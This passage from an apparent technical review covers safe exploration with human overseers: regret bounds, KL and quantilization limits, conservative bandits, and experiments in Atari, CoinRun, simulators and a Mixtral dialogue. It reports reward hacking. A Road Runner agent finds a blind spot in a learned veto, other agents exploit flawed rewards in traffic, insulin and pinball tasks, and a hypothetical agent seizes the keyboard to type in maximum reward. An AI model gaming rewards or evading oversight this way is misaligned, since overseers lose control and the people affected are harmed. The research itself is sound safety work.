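| 100 | 930,000 | 10^202 |

At ten steps a second, 10^22 steps take about 30 trillion years. The table also makes the theorem look stronger than it is by leaving out the other factors. When the proof relies on VC dimension, one of them is log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With that factor included and the rest set to 1, the bound for ten dimensions is several million, although the agent cannot lose more than one million.

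This happens because the agent needs an answer near every situation it might meet, and the number of answers required grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Covering a line from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes about ten answers, while covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about ten billion. The algorithm compensates by tolerating greater distances between a situation and the nearest answer. For a million steps, its distance threshold rises from 0.001 in one dimension to 0.28 in ten, so each mistake can do much more damage.

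Traps do not seem to be the reason for this exponent. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same one in 2012 for infinite worlds in which every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce how often the agent needs to ask for help. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem is useful in practice only if a few numbers can describe everything that affects safety.

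### Becoming better than the overseer

Kosoy avoided the cost of dimension in 2019 by assuming finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis in this scheme, called delegative reinforcement learning, describes both the world and the overseer. The overseer has to meet two conditions in every state:

- they never take an action that destroys long-term value, such as entering a trap;
- they take an optimal action with a probability above some ε.

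An overseer who picks at random among ten safe routes meets both conditions if ε is slightly below 0.1. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy and proves that the agent's average loss still tends to zero as it becomes more far-sighted. The robot would learn to take the best route every time, even though its overseer takes that route one time in ten. An agent that always delegated would do no better than the overseer, so its average loss would not tend to zero.

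The algorithm divides time into intervals and samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs at the start of each one. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, and delegates to the overseer whenever a remaining hypothesis implies that the overseer would never take the planned action.

The number of requests is limited because the agent learns from each one. At each request, the drawn hypothesis gives the planned action a probability above ε, another hypothesis gives it zero, and both hypotheses have a weight of at least η. Observing the overseer's action therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least about ηε on average. With N equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty starts at ln N, so the agent can make at most about ln N/(ηε) requests.

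With a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the regret grows like H^(3/4) and, with high probability, the number of requests grows like H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, these powers are about 32,000 and 32. But the factors multiplying them are large. For 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an ε of 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10^14 steps, even if its unspecified constant is only 1.

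Plaut and colleagues describe this bound as growing linearly with the number of states. As printed, it instead contains the number of hypotheses raised to the power 3/2, which can be worse. Suppose each of 20 rooms has two switches, one safe and one fatal, and the robot doesn't know which is which. There are then 2^20, or about a million, hypotheses, so the bound contains a factor of about a billion, even though the robot could learn which switches are safe by watching the overseer press one in each room. Kosoy left bounds based on the number of states for future work.

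### Trial runs as a form of help

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when that policy runs. In a large class of worlds with traps, the agent's regret after T steps is of the order of √T, and the trial runs last only about log T steps in total. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. In small grid worlds, the algorithm outperformed two standard algorithms that don't get this help.

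| | States | Help | Regret | Amount of help | Bounds also depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | infinite | overseer's action | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | L and the policy class |
| Kosoy | finite | overseer's action | H^(3/4) | H^(1/4) | number of hypotheses |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | finite | trial runs | T^(1/2) | log T | severity of traps |

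The trial runs give the best rates, but they are harder to provide than answers. Someone has to find out, without suffering the consequences, what a possibly fatal policy would do. That requires the kind of accurate simulator that Kosoy thinks may not exist. Plaut and colleagues also point out that when irreversible actions are as bad as possible, both the regret and the amount of help in the third row become proportional to T.

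### Whether similar situations call for similar actions

An agent that has no explicit hypotheses about the world seems to need some assumption like local generalization. If any departure from the overseer's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for overseers with a finite VC dimension.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalization might fail for a description that uses size alone, but they argue that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a reliable way to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones, and does not need to know the better description or the value of L.

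This reply leaves the problem of choosing a measure of distance. Almost any world can be described in a way that satisfies the assumption, by placing situations far apart when they call for different actions. But a measure based on that description already contains much of the knowledge about danger that the agent was supposed to get from its overseer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm depends on perfect distances, and that building the practical equivalent, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, remains a major open problem.

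The agent also cannot tell when L is large. In the corridor example, an L of 1,000 would mean that moving 0.001 along the corridor could turn a safe action into a fatal one. The limit on extra risk would then be 32 instead of 0.032, which is no limit at all, yet the robot would behave as before. And no measure of distance helps with a danger that the robot's sensors miss, such as the live cable under the carpet.

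### Overseers who err or answer late

Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the overseer might take it under every remaining hypothesis. This inference is valid only if the overseer never enters a trap, even by accident. If the overseer is a tired cleaner with a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing a fatal switch, hypotheses that describe the cleaner correctly no longer rule out pressing it. The agent could then press the switch without asking whenever it draws a false hypothesis under which pressing it is the best action.

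Plaut and colleagues allow a worse overseer, because they promise only that the agent will do nearly as well as the overseer. If the overseer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the agent's chance is about 5 per cent plus its regret. The proof assumes that the overseer always makes the same choice in the same situation, so it allows for consistent bad habits but not occasional slips. One careless answer would stay in the agent's records and could make the wrong action look familiar in every situation within the distance threshold.

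Both schemes also assume that help arrives within the same step. If a driver needs two seconds to take over a car that makes ten decisions a second, the car has to make 20 decisions alone in a situation it has identified as unfamiliar. Neither proof covers those decisions. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent has a safe way to do nothing. A cleaning robot can usually stop in a corridor, but a car can't safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway. Liaw and Plaut assume that their agent without an overseer has such an option.

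## Arguments and proofs on how far a bounded agent can exceed its overseer

Most proofs about bounded agents show only that the agent will eventually do about as well as its overseer. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance, but only in finite worlds where the overseer sometimes takes the best action. How far the other agents can exceed their overseer depends on whether the bound limits which actions they take, limits how often they take them, or sets a minimum on the reward they earn.

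### Favouring the better of two familiar actions

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether their 2020 agent would become indistinguishable from its overseer as β, its level of pessimism, approached 1, and they found a counterexample. The overseer tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2, so it averages 0.75 per step. Cohen and Hutter proved that, for every β below 1, the agent's long-run share of heads almost surely stays above one half.

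The proof relies on later rewards counting for less. The overseer's value is 0.75 before every toss, and the agent must eventually match it from every point in its history, including just before it picks tails. If the agent alternated tails and heads from there, it would pick each half the time, but the lower reward would come first. With a discount factor of 0.99, that sequence has a value of about 0.7487, slightly below 0.75. So after picking tails, the agent soon has to pick enough heads to make up the difference.

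With this discount factor, the proof guarantees only that the agent will pick heads about 50.07 per cent of the time. The agent would probably do much better. Once every world-model on its shortlist predicts both rewards correctly, the plan with the best worst case is to pick heads every time, which earns 1 per step.

Cohen and Hutter also imagine an outside observer who suspects that the coin favours heads. If the overseer made every choice, this observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99 per cent certain of a bias. With the agent, the observer reaches that certainty with probability 1. This is compatible with their theorem about unprecedented events. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover this event, the agent will probably leave the decisive choice to the overseer, whose ordinary coin toss then convinces the observer.

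### Ten right settings in a row

The gain can be much larger when a task requires many familiar actions in the right order. Suppose a flooded basement has ten valves with ten settings each, and only one combination drains the water. The human cleaner doesn't know it and picks each setting at random, so the chance of getting all ten right is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The robot has worked out the combination from a plan of the pipes.

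| Bound on the robot | Highest chance of draining the basement |
|---|---|
| Only actions the cleaner might take | 100 per cent |
| Lifetime KL budget of about 23 nats | 100 per cent |
| Lifetime KL budget of 10 nats | 46 per cent |
| Quantilization over whole plans, with q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |

Under the first bound, the agent can be certain to succeed, because the cleaner might choose each of the right settings. Under a KL limit, making sure of each right setting uses ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of the limit, so making sure of all ten uses about 23 nats. The quantilizer's chance of success can be at most 100 times the cleaner's.

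Suppose another combination pumps the water into the server room, and the cleaner is just as unlikely to choose it. Every figure in the table also applies to this combination, because the bounds depend only on the cleaner's probabilities. If the robot earns reward for a dry basement floor, it earns the same amount from both combinations. So the bounds that allow the robot to drain the basement also allow it to flood the server room, and the quantilizer almost rules out both.

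A lifetime KL budget leaves much less room for small, steady improvements. Picking heads 1,000 times in a row uses 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats. With 23 nats, which is enough to set all ten valves, an agent can raise its expected number of heads in 1,000 tosses only from 500 to about 607. Over 100,000 tosses, the same budget raises the share of heads only to about 51 per cent. Over a long run, a fixed budget therefore keeps the agent's everyday work close to the overseer's level but still allows one very unusual plan.

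Designers could let the budget grow with the length of the run. If it grew by 0.023 nats per step, the agent could keep its share of heads near 61 per cent indefinitely. But after 100,000 steps the budget would be 2,300 nats, enough for a hundred plans as improbable as the one with the valves.

### Patterns that people miss

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their 2020 agent would outperform many human overseers at complex tasks. When its pessimism parameter β is near 0, the agent is close to optimal given what it knows, whereas people are not. Unless performance drops sharply as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person. To judge how much better, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. They tentatively answer "very often", and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent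 to exploit such patterns.

However, with β at 0.99, the safety theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In the earlier example of a 20-bit exception, β had to be about 0.999999995. The patterns that matter are therefore those an agent can be almost completely sure of.

Reaching that level of certainty may not take much more evidence. Suppose the floors stay clean longer on nights when the cleaner happens to vacuum before mopping, and the cleaner hasn't noticed. The robot at first considers a real pattern and a coincidence equally likely, and each night's results are twice as likely if the pattern is real. It needs 7 nights to become 99 per cent certain and 28 to reach 99.9999995 per cent.

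But this works only because the cleaner sometimes vacuums first. If nobody had ever vacuumed first, ordinary nights would never refute a world-model in which doing so leads to disaster. The argument therefore gives reason to expect gains from choosing better among familiar actions, as in the coin example, but little reason to expect new methods.

The assumption that performance doesn't drop sharply is also questionable. Over any limited period, the agent's advantage must disappear as β approaches 1, because the agent would leave nearly every decision to its overseer. The argument does not show that the agent becomes safe enough before this happens. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal motivation and say that only experiments can settle how agents compare with overseers in complex environments.

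### Achievements that no overseer can reach

The theorems about unprecedented events apply equally to good and bad events, so a sufficiently cautious robot might avoid being the first to drain the basement, just as it avoids being the first to flood the server room.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a Golden Handcuffs agent cannot achieve an outcome if it requires superhuman performance that none of the overseers can achieve. They suggest that more powerful or adventurous overseers might help, if formal verification can show that those overseers are safe. But designers would then need another way to build a safe overseer with the ability they wanted from the agent.

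The limit applies only to events that are simple enough for the agent's level of caution. Specifying one combination of ten valve settings takes about 33 bits, so there is no guarantee that an agent with an L of 2^30 won't be the first to set it. "The basement is dry again" might take fewer bits to specify, which would put it off limits. A slightly better cleaning schedule may have no short description that sets it apart from earlier ones, so the agent could adopt it. Many achievements people might want from a superhuman agent, such as the first cure for a disease, are easy to describe in words, but it is less clear whether a short program could recognise them from the agent's record.

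Cohen and colleagues also concede that using a KL limit to keep an agent close to a base policy "limits the upside of RL" because it gives up optimal policies, and that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence. They write that their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance" but does have one to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". They do not prove how far above human level such an agent would get. The valve and coin examples suggest that this depends heavily on whether the gains come from a few rare plans or from many small improvements.

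### Keeping a share of the overseer's reward

Another line of research avoids this ceiling by setting a lower bound on the agent's reward instead of restricting its actions. The agent may do anything as long as its reward never falls too far below that of a trusted baseline policy, which serves as the overseer.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can never afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue. They model this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and its choices do not affect what the options pay later. One option is the default, with an average reward of μ₀. At every step t, the learner must satisfy

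expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

In the company's case, α is 0.1. The learner's budget is the amount by which a cautious estimate of its earnings exceeds this minimum. Before trying another option, the learner assumes the option will earn the least that the evidence allows. If that would make the budget negative, the learner takes the default. With μ₀ at 0.5, each default choice adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so nine default choices add enough to the budget for one test.

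Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best option, which may be much better than the default. For K alternatives and n steps, their algorithm's regret is of the order of

√(Kn) + K/(αμ₀)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual price of learning and the second is the price of the bound. With four alternatives and a million steps, the terms are 2,000 and 80. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an added cost of this order in the worst case. A simpler method, which builds up a large budget first and then explores freely, multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. If an adversary sets the rewards, the added term for their method rises to K/(αμ₀)², or 1,600.

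Since the average loss per step tends to zero, the bound does not reduce final performance, but it can delay learning. According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), a later algorithm of this kind often plays the baseline for a very long time before it explores.

The problem is harder when actions have lasting effects. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can look safe for one step yet lead to a state from which the agent can no longer meet the bound. Returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget, because the agent may be in a worse state than the baseline would have reached. Their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √T over T steps, but it may have to follow the baseline for about √T of them, whereas in bandits that number stays roughly constant.

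### What a bound on reward leaves open

Garcelon and colleagues assume in their proof that the environment is ergodic, which rules out traps. Their bound therefore limits the loss from recoverable mistakes but does not cover irreversible ones.

A bound on total reward also allows very bad periods. If the baseline earns 10 a night and α is 0.1, a robot that has followed the baseline for 100 nights can then earn nothing for 11 nights. Over a million steps with μ₀ at 0.5, the agent can finish 50,000 behind the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) sets a tighter limit for bandits, allowing the expected total loss relative to the baseline to grow at most logarithmically.

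*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the bound to each episode, meaning one complete run from a fixed starting state, so the agent cannot save up a budget. Its algorithm, StepMix, blends the baseline with a more exploratory policy and keeps a pessimistic estimate of the blend's expected reward above the threshold. Over many episodes, its regret is of the same order as without the bound. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is even stricter, requiring every choice to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's.

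The bound on each episode applies to expected reward, so it does not ensure that a robot suffers no damage while it learns to walk, although Li and colleagues say it can. A policy that earns 20 in half of all episodes and 0 in the rest has the same expected reward as a baseline that earns 10 in every episode. It therefore satisfies the bound even if a reward of 0 means that the robot has fallen down the stairs.

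*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends the approach to learning from comparisons, the kind of feedback developers use to fine-tune language models. At each step, a user picks the better of two answers. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality, and the paper shows that copying an earlier safety test unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to time. If each answer is instead scored by its probability of beating the best available answer, the regret added by the bound does not grow with the length of the run. But the bound counts only the better answer in each pair, so it permits a harmful answer as long as the baseline's answer appears beside it.

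A bound on reward also does not protect against unintended reward, because it depends on the same number the agent might exploit. If Cohen and Hutter's agent in Oxford took over the keyboard and typed in the highest possible reward, it would satisfy the bound, and the extra reward would add to its budget for further exploration. A rule against actions the overseer would never take would forbid this, however much reward it brought.

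## Experiments in games and simulated tasks

Nobody can run the ideal agents from the proofs, but researchers have tested simpler, related agents in video games and simulators. There they can count every catastrophe and request for help, and compare an agent's specified reward with the one its designers wanted. Most of these agents are neural networks, which may fail to detect that a situation is new.

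### The human labour behind a veto

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn three Atari games and blocked its catastrophic actions. The person checked every frame for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. Each block replaced the agent's action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

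The experiments used catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own barriers; and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

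Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger stops seeing examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

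An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner. In this game an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The corner looked different from the rest of the screen, which is presumably why the Blocker failed there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the network, which cut deaths by a factor of 20.

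An agent seeking reward under a learned veto in effect searches for the veto's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human player would never get stuck scoring this way. A bound based on how people play might therefore have ruled it out, although a network trained to learn that bound could also make mistakes.

The researchers estimated the cost of oversight with a simple formula:

labour = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

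In Pong, the human labour came to about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). It was this low because the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. After training, it did so about once every 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimate was at least a year.

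Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale. Among other remedies, they suggested calling in the person only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, and most later experiments tried this.

### Asking a simulated parent

Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, tested an agent in gridworlds, which are small grids of square cells. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent asked an overseer, called the parent, before acting. It proposed two actions, and the parent picked one or rejected both. The agent judged familiarity by the four cells next to it. If it had already asked f times in the same surroundings, it asked again with probability p^f. After ten requests, this probability is about 90 per cent when p is 0.99 and 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5.

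In one gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The parent could also compare recorded clips of the agent's behaviour afterwards. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs:

| Method | Deaths during training | Requests before acting | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
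| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agent needed about as many answers as the one that learned only from comparisons, but it got them before acting instead of after drowning. Few answers were enough because four neighbouring cells have a limited number of combinations, and a warning about one stretch of shore applies to every stretch like it. If a danger depended on anything further away, a description of only those four cells would make it look familiar.

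The agent also learned to do better than its parent. In a gridworld garden, a parent that habitually walked clockwise watered about two plants in ten steps. The agent showed the parent pairs of clips, which grew from one step to four with 1,000 queries at each length, and learned to water more than five plants, nearly the best possible result. The parent only had to recognise the better outcome, not know how to achieve it. This method no longer strictly limits the agent to actions the parent would take, since the agent may do anything the parent approves of after seeing it.

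In these tests, a program played the parent in place of a person. It calculated the exact value of every clip, so its answers were always right. Frye and Feige acknowledge that experiments with human feedback are still needed.

### Pessimism without world-models

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent takes far too long to compute. In 2021 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, looked for a form of pessimism that needs less computation, with Cohen as mentor. The team was Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke.

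The team started with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each state without modelling the world. Their agent keeps a range of estimates for each action and judges the action by a low quantile of that range. Suppose it gives a shortcut a 90 per cent chance of having value 0.8 and a 10 per cent chance of having value 0, while the usual route certainly has value 0.5. The shortcut has the higher average value, 0.72, but its value at the 5 per cent quantile is 0, so the agent takes the usual route.

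The team tested this in a gridworld surrounded by cliffs, where an agent that stepped over the edge would receive a reward of 0 forever. The overseer moved at random but never over the edge. The agent never fell, and it eventually outperformed the overseer and stopped asking for help. These results are consistent with the 2020 theorems, but the test was easy, because in a world with so few states a lookup table of the overseer's actions would also have kept the agent safe.

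The method that needs less computation also lacks the safety guarantee proved in 2020. That proof requires a world-model in which an unprecedented event ends all reward, and a table of action values contains no such model. The agent is cautious about actions it has seldom seen tried, but this may not protect it from a new event that follows a familiar action.

The team planned to move on to balancing a pole on a cart, where positions and speeds vary continuously and exact states seldom recur. The project's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the table version as done, the version for continuous tasks as in progress, and a faithful Bayesian version and another neural-network version as on hold. The project therefore does not establish whether low quantiles work when an agent has to generalise.

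### Which signals of uncertainty work

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, trained an ensemble of five agents on it, but averaging their choices did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the character can't change course in mid-air. The group suspected that averaging mixed the agents' plans from one step to the next. The ensemble's uncertainty did help to predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, and an agent needs that kind of warning to ask for help in time.

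Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later added an overseer in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall because it had learned to go right instead of to collect coins. A second agent, trained on the altered levels, served as the overseer. The researchers compared several signals for when the first agent should hand over control. They tested each signal on 1,000 levels and varied its threshold, so that they could compare signals at the same share of steps handed over.

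Five of the signals used the agent's action probabilities. With one, for example, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. All five led to better results than no help, even when the agent seldom asked, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, a network that learns what ordinary observations look like and flags any that differ greatly. It barely beat the action-based signals when using the screen image, and did better when using the agent's internal representation of the image. Asking for help at random steps worked about as well as the best version of Deep SVDD and clearly better than the action-based signals. Trinh and colleagues think random requests helped because they came early, while the overseer could still guide the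 character to the coin.

To see how much better a signal could be, the researchers trained two policies on the altered levels to decide when to call the overseer. A real designer could not do this, because the agent would meet the new situation only after its release. The policy that saw the screen handed the overseer 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and none when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation handed over 6.1 per cent with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, and tended to call the overseer near ledges. Both policies did much better than every practical signal, and also better than the overseer playing alone.

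Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin. During training, the agent could earn the reward just by going right, so tracking the coin was unnecessary. If the representation omits the coin, no signal computed from it can show that the coin has moved. The coin is in plain view, unlike the live cable under the carpet, but the network discards that information.

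In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 23 methods in 19 tasks ranging from grid mazes and video games to a simulated robot arm. They penalized the agent for each step of help and combined its results at several penalty sizes into one score. No method was best in more than three tasks, and random requests again beat more elaborate methods in several. Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun in 2024, but signals based on action probabilities significantly outperformed it in 10 of the 19 tasks, so success in one game is weak evidence that a signal will work elsewhere.

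Designers also have to choose the threshold before the agent meets the new situations. Danesh and colleagues chose it by running trials on the training tasks, with a deliberately weakened agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the overseer. In most tasks, this worked almost as well as choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test. They excluded tasks for which they could not build a suitable weakened agent, so the method may be less reliable in general.

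Relying on a single threshold was a larger weakness. When the researchers instead trained a network on the test tasks, with the overseer present, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 tasks. Such networks usually did better when they received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal representation, which fits the explanation of the missing coin.

Random requests for help worked well in these experiments, but they would not reliably protect an agent from traps. Suppose a level contains one step that is fatal unless the overseer takes it. An agent that hands over 10 per cent of its steps at random would survive one time in ten. Both studies measured reward in tasks that restart, where help at many moments can improve the result. Their agents also did not learn from the overseer's answers, so their need for help never fell. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also makes random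 requests, but it uses each answer to correct later choices.

An agent can also use uncertainty to adjust its own caution. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation. The critic becomes more or less conservative depending on how uncertain its estimate is. This cut violations by about 40 per cent, with competitive or higher reward.

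### Copying the best human runs

The agents described so far either asked for help or could have their actions vetoed. Quantilization instead limits how much more often an agent takes an action than its overseer would. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested it in three games with flawed rewards. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top fraction q of recorded human runs, as ranked by the flawed reward.

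Ordinary reward-seeking agents exploited the flaw in every game. In Mountain Car, where the aim was to drive to a finish line, the reward was based on distance to the right, and the agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In Hopper, the reward was based on how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, so the robot leaned until it fell. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and kept scoring indefinitely.

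The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reward-seekers in all three games, but somewhat less than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, because the top 1 per cent of human runs also earned more true reward. Larger values of q brought little gain over imitation.

Video Pinball was the only one of the three games that met the conditions of the theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward could only be a loss. But the guarantee concerns the worst hidden loss and does not ensure an improvement on imitation in a particular game. The networks also only approximated the top runs, so the exact cap of 1/q on each behaviour no longer held.

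### Limiting actions or limiting states

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns entirely from a fixed dataset, and its designers commonly keep it close to the recorded actions or states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that this addresses gaps in the data, which are a different problem from a flawed reward. They studied agents that keep acting in a simulator, and left to future work whether offline methods would also prevent agents from exploiting rewards.

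The agents had flawed rewards in four simulated tasks and in a language-model task, where the two kinds of limit are equivalent. In a traffic simulator, for example, the reward was average speed, and an unrestrained agent used its cars to block the slip roads so that the motorway flowed freely. Total commuting time was about 25 times as long as under the base policy, which imitated ordinary driving.

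Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of keeping an agent close to a base policy. One penalises differences in action probabilities, as developers of language models usually do, and the other penalises differences in occupancy, the share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. In a simulator of diabetes care, an agent rewarded for saving money could give slightly less insulin at each step. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty directly discourages that drift.

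They also tried two measures of distance, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. With P for the agent's share of time and p for the base policy's, the latter is

χ² = sum of P × (P/p − 1)

which equals e^D − 1, where D is the Rényi divergence of order 2. Suppose an agent spends 1 per cent of its time in a state where the base policy spends a millionth. That state adds about 100 to χ² but only about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence.

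In the next table, 0 stands for the base policy's true reward and 100 for that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. The figures come from the median of five runs:

| What the limit applies to | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood sugar | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | 70 | 1 | −3 | 18 |
| Actions, χ² | 73 | 0 | −8 | 14 |
| Occupancy, KL | 76 | 6 | 81 | 37 |
| Occupancy, χ² | 84 | 11 | 86 | 124 |

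Both kinds of limit prevented the collapse, but limits on actions barely improved on the base policy in two of the tasks. Limits on occupancy did better in all four. The figure of 124 is possible because the agent trained on the true reward did not find the best policy in the gridworld. The researchers chose the strength of each limit by its effect on the true reward, which real designers cannot see, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

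A theorem supports the use of χ². Let r be the correlation between the flawed and the true reward over everything the base policy does. If the agent never enters a state or takes an action there that the base policy never would, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains over the base policy measured in standard deviations. With r at 0.8 and a gain of 1 in the flawed reward, the guaranteed true gain is about 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the guarantee falls to −0.25, so the agent could do worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on average differences in action probabilities can give such a guarantee. The KL limit that Cohen and colleagues analysed is stricter, because it covers whole sequences of actions and so also restricts the states an agent can reach.

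Occupancy is hard to measure in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the agents still entered situations the base policy never reached, because the network had received too little training to penalise those situations properly. More training greatly reduced such visits.

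Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's objective, training it to maximise reward under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the flawed one. This applies the 2020 agent's pessimism to rewards instead of worlds. Across five tasks, the new agent beat the earlier method on worst-case reward and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case advantage is unsurprising, since the agent is trained on that measure. The measure also leaves out runs that enter situations the base policy never reaches, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit.

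In the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues think the network may have missed some. They call better detection of such rare cases an open problem, as Plaut and colleagues do for agents that ask for help.

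## Experiments on language models and the record of their training

A language model tuned for reward is a practical case of an agent held close to an imitation of its overseers. It first learns to predict human text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token it writes is an action. When developers then tune it for reward, the text-trained model serves as the base policy and stands in for the people who wrote the text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a common objective for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer:

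expected value of [reward − c × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the base policy. The model receives a penalty of c for every nat of KL divergence between them.

### A teacher that fell silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of their theorem about KL limits in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

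A fixed penalty per nat of divergence did not work well in this setting. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a larger penalty the agent never started to improve. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard divergence budget for each episode into the network. Before each token, one output of the network sets what fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program then blends the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's so that the divergence matches that amount.

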